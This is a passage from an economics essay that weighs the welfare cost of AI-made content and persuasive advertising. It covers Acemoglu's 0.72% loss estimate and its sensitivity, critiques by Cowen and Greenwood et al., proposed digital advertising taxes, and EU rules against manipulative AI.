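Here D is the amount of AI-made content on the market, η sets its scale and β measures how much the clutter bothers people. Cheaper AI lowers prices but increases D, which makes everything harder to find, including work by people. In the simulations, more AI content always raised total welfare when β was 0.5. At higher values of β, it raised welfare at first and then reduced it, severely so when β was 2.5 or more.

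The result therefore depends on β, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI can't match the best human work, so that adding more AI work mainly gets in the way. That assumption already looks out of date for persuasion, since AI has beaten elite debaters. If AI-made work is as good as what it displaces, a larger supply could benefit people, although they would still need help finding what they want.

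Counts of AI-made content don't measure the clutter people experience either. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of the new ones by late 2024. In a separate check of articles in Google's search results, Graphite put AI's share at only about 14%. Both figures are rough, because detection software makes mistakes and people may have edited many of the articles. But if they are anywhere near right, most AI-written articles had few readers, and Google's ranking was filtering out much of the clutter.

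The unread articles still use computing power, and search engines have to sort through them. Like junk mail, this waste comes from competition only in a limited sense. Publishers add pages because each one costs almost nothing and might bring in a few visitors, and they don't bear the harm of making other pages harder to find. A single publisher that owned every site would have less reason to add pages, since the new ones would mostly take readers from its old ones.

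## Estimates of the loss to the whole economy

The research firm WARC forecasts that advertisers will spend about $1.34 trillion worldwide in 2026 (Podnews, *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution*, 2026). That is about 1.1% of the $126.3 trillion in world output forecast in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). WARC expects American advertising spending to reach $1,395 a person, or roughly $477 billion, which is about 1.5% of FocusEconomics' figure of $32.1 trillion for American GDP.

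Advertising grew at roughly the same rate as the world economy for decades, but in June it reached its highest share of GDP since WPP Media's records began in 1999, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) reports that two forecasters expect advertising to grow by 11% this year. The IMF's figures imply that the dollar value of world output will grow by about 7%.

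Part of the explanation fits the contest models. AI helps start-ups enter a market, and established companies spend more to keep their place. But 2026 also had the Olympics, a football World Cup and American midterm elections, and Chinese companies have been advertising more abroad. WARC also thinks AI tools have raised the return on adverts, which would lead firms to buy more of them even without rivals.

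If advertising had grown only as fast as world output this year, advertisers would have spent about $60 billion less, or 0.05% of output. Even if AI caused all of that extra spending, it would be a small part of the economy. The harm could still be larger, because advertising budgets don't include the time people lose or the bad purchases they make.

The budgets also include a lot that isn't waste, since part of the money is a transfer to the platforms' owners and some adverts are useful to the people who see them. But WARC's figure covers what advertisers spend on media, so it leaves out much of the work that firms' own marketing staff do. The real waste could therefore be more or less than 1.1% of output.

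### A quarter of GDP

Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer made a much broader count in a 1995 article, *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion*. They went through American occupations and guessed how much of each consists of persuading people. They counted all of the work of lawyers, actors and public relations staff, and about three-quarters of the time of managers and salespeople. In 2013 Gerry Antioch repeated the exercise for an Australian Treasury journal and put the share at 30%.

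These figures depend on guesses about how people spend their working day, and they include useful persuasion as well as waste. A nurse who talks a patient into taking their medicine is persuading someone, and so is a teacher who gets a class interested in algebra. McCloskey and Klamer regarded most such talk as valuable, since people who are free to refuse have to be convinced. The figures give a rough idea of how much work persuasive AI might change, but they don't measure how much of that work only offsets rival efforts.

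### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, tried to estimate the harm itself. Most of the paper is about AI's benefits, which he expected to add a modest 0.93% to 1.16% to American GDP over ten years if AI led to little extra investment. He then considered "new bad tasks", meaning work that AI makes possible and that earns money while leaving people worse off. His examples include deepfakes, misleading adverts and addictive social media. For these tasks,

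change in welfare = change in output − external cost

To put numbers on this, he used the 2023 draft of Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students who felt trapped on TikTok and Instagram:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| What users would need to be paid to quit alone (average of $59 and $47) | $53 a month |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit (average of $28 and $10) | $19 a month |
| Net loss per dollar of revenue (19 ÷ 53) | 0.36 |
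| Revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X | $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP |
| Spending on IT security | $78 billion, or 0.28% |
| Spending by attackers, assumed to be a third of that | $26 billion, or 0.09% |
| Total revenue and spending | about 2% of US GDP |
| Loss of welfare (2% × 0.36) | 0.72% of US GDP |

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.36 gives 0.0072, or 0.72%, the figure in the paper's introduction and conclusion. The section with this calculation mistakenly gives 0.072%, in both the May 2024 draft and the journal version. A loss of 0.72% was equivalent to about $200 billion a year at the time. GDP would meanwhile appear to rise by 2%, which illustrates Turner's point that growth figures can miss harm.

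A loss of 0.72% would be more than three-quarters of the 0.93% that Acemoglu expected AI to add to GDP, but this comparison overstates the relative size of the harm because his forecast of the benefits is out of date. The forecast relies on experiments published in 2023, which used much weaker models, and leaves out scientific discovery because he expected no large advances within ten years.

To get the ratio of 0.36, Acemoglu assumes that the platforms can collect the $53 as revenue. If an app earned only $20 a month from each user and did the same harm, the ratio would be 0.95. He points out that his assumption may therefore understate the loss per dollar.

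But the ratio also counts only the users and leaves out the advertisers, who pay for these apps because they expect to sell more. The omission matters little if their adverts merely cancel each other out, but if the adverts bring people products they are glad to have, the loss is less than $19.

### How far the answer moves

Acemoglu divided the $460 billion by American GDP to get 1.64%, but the $460 billion is mostly worldwide revenue. Only the TikTok figure covers the United States alone. The same revenue was about 0.43% of world output in 2023, about a quarter of Acemoglu's percentage.

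Two-thirds of the revenue belongs to Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube. About $238 billion of its $307 billion comes from adverts, and the rest includes cloud computing and phones. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask students whether they would prefer a world without Google's search engine. They did ask about map apps, and found no trap. Acemoglu acknowledges that only a fraction of digital advertising is manipulative, and that adverts on Google search may be less manipulative than others.

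Applying the students' ratio to IT security makes little sense, because people don't buy security for fear of missing out. Security is closer to Tullock's example of theft. If attackers and defenders only cancel each other's efforts, all of their spending is wasted, and the loss from IT security would be 0.37% of GDP instead of the 0.13% included in the estimate.

The student valuations have also changed since the draft that Acemoglu used. In the later version, users would need an average of $51 to quit alone and would pay $15 for everyone to quit, which lowers the ratio to 0.29. Counting the wishes of students who didn't use the apps would raise it. In the draft, the average payment for a shutdown rises from $19 to $30 when they are included. Changing these inputs has the following effects:

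| Change to the calculation | Revenue and spending, % of US GDP | Net loss per dollar | Loss, % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Include students who don't use the apps | 2.0 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Use the later valuations | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Count half of the worldwide revenue as American | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Leave out Alphabet | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social media only, half of it American, with the later valuations | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

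The one-half share is an assumption, and TikTok's revenue is not halved because that figure already covered only the United States. The last row is the most defensible because it applies the students' answers only to the kind of service they were asked about. It still relies on the assumption that the average American feels the same way about social media as a college student who volunteered for the experiment.

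None of these rows measures what AI adds. The companies earned this revenue in 2023, when generative AI had barely begun to affect their business, yet the calculation treats all of it as if new AI tasks had created it. The calculation also doesn't isolate competition between companies, since this kind of trap can arise without such competition.

### Objections to counting only the bad tasks

The economist Tyler Cowen criticised an early draft of Acemoglu's paper in a Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He mainly objected that Acemoglu left out the benefits of new products. People can gain far more from a product that becomes available for the first time than from a small fall in the price of something they already buy. Cowen also found no evidence in the paper that most new AI products would be harmful.

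He was particularly doubtful about extending the social media result to AI. He argued that people use the image generator Midjourney because it is fun, not because their friends use it and they would be left out otherwise. This is a strong objection to applying the students' ratio to AI products in general, but it is weaker for the AI that recommends posts on TikTok, because that AI is part of the product students said they would pay to shut down.

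Acemoglu accepted that good new tasks could raise productivity, perhaps by more than AI's savings on existing work. He counted these gains as zero because they are hard to measure and because he thought the industry was more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. The industry's priorities may justify expecting fewer good tasks, but not counting them as zero while estimating the bad ones. The 0.72% is therefore an estimate of one possible harm, not of AI's overall effect on welfare. Acemoglu called the numbers "merely suggestive" and thought they could be too low if manipulative uses of AI spread.

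### The case for digital advertising

Jeremy Greenwood, Yueyuan Ma and Mehmet Yorukoglu reached a much more favourable conclusion in *"You Will": A Macroeconomic Analysis of Digital Advertising*, first released in 2021. In their model, people learn about products and prices from adverts, which makes firms compete harder on price. Advertising revenue also pays for free media.

Digital adverts do this with less waste because firms can direct them at likely buyers. If one television viewer in 200 is looking for a mattress, a firm must pay for 200 views to reach one shopper. If a digital system finds groups in which one person in 20 is looking, the firm needs only 20 views. That frees the attention of the other 180 people, though the platform will probably sell it to another advertiser.

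Greenwood and colleagues fitted the model to the American economy and found that digital advertising made consumers significantly better off, with richer consumers paying for a disproportionate share of the benefit. But they also worked out a combination of taxes and subsidies that would improve on the market outcome.

The result follows partly from modelling adverts as informative. Adverts that only move customers between near-identical brands would add much less. Greenwood and colleagues disagree with Acemoglu most about the free services, which they count as a large part of the benefit and he counts as the source of the harm. Both could be right about different products, such as free television and TikTok.

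The same disagreement will matter for AI. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) predicts that adverts will be the main way to make AI services affordable to large numbers of people. WPP has an interest in this view because it sells advertising services, but a free assistant could be a large benefit to someone who can't pay for a subscription. The size of that benefit would depend on whether the adverts influenced the assistant's advice.

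### What a tax would need to know

Economists' standard remedy for an external cost is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose one mattress advert is worth 2 cents to the firm that shows it, but 1.5 cents of that is profit taken from the other firm. The viewer gets 0.3 cents' worth of useful information and loses 0.4 cents' worth of time. The right tax on this advert is

1.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6 cents

The firm would then show it only if making and placing it used less than 0.4 cents' worth of resources. Now suppose a newcomer with a cheaper mattress shows an advert that takes 0.5 cents from rivals and saves the viewer 1 cent, with the same loss of time. The sum is −0.1 cents, so this advert should get a small subsidy, and a single tax rate would be wrong for at least one of the two adverts.

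To set the tax well, a government would need to know how much of each advert's effect is business stealing, what viewers learn from it and what their attention is worth. It would also need to know whether the service the advert pays for benefits its users or traps them. The studies of statins, antidepressants and colas measured only some of this and required years of data, and their results differed between products.

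A tax also might not reduce the number of adverts. In the earlier auction, a view is worth 2 cents to one mattress firm and 1.8 cents to the other. If the government adds a 5% tax to the price, the second firm lowers its bid to 1.71 cents. The first firm still wins and pays 1.8 cents in total, as before, but 0.09 cents of that is now tax. The viewer sees the same advert, and the tax comes entirely out of the platform's revenue.

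In 2024 Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, which would reduce a platform's reward for holding people's attention. Suppose a large platform is considering a feature that would cost $30 million and bring in $50 million of advertising. With the tax it would keep only $25 million of that revenue, so it would drop the idea. The tax could therefore block useful features, such as a more accurate search engine, as well as harmful ones, such as a more compulsive video feed.

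In 2019, Paul Romer proposed a related tax on targeted digital adverts, with higher rates for bigger companies. Both proposals would push platforms towards subscriptions, since subscription revenue would not be taxed. A company paid by subscription has less to gain from an extra hour of use, though it still has to keep people from cancelling. Some users would lose a free service they like.

Existing taxes are much lower. In 2020 Austria extended its 5% advertising tax to online adverts sold by large companies, and Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Maryland's tax on digital adverts, which first applied to revenue from 2022, has rates of 2.5% to 10% depending on the company's size, and companies have fought it in court. Google responded to the Austrian and British taxes by adding surcharges of 5% and 2% to its advertisers'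 bills. Those surcharges don't show who ultimately pays, because advertisers can lower their bids. They are also a poor guide to the effects of a 50% tax, because at 5% the platform in the example would keep $47.5 million and go ahead with its feature.

### European limits on manipulation

The European Union restricts particular methods instead of taxing adverts. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their sites in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and from targeting adverts at children by profiling them. These rules could stop a companion app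 from exploiting a lonely teenager. But under the AI Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself, so two mattress firms could still use AI to send everyone twice as many truthful adverts.
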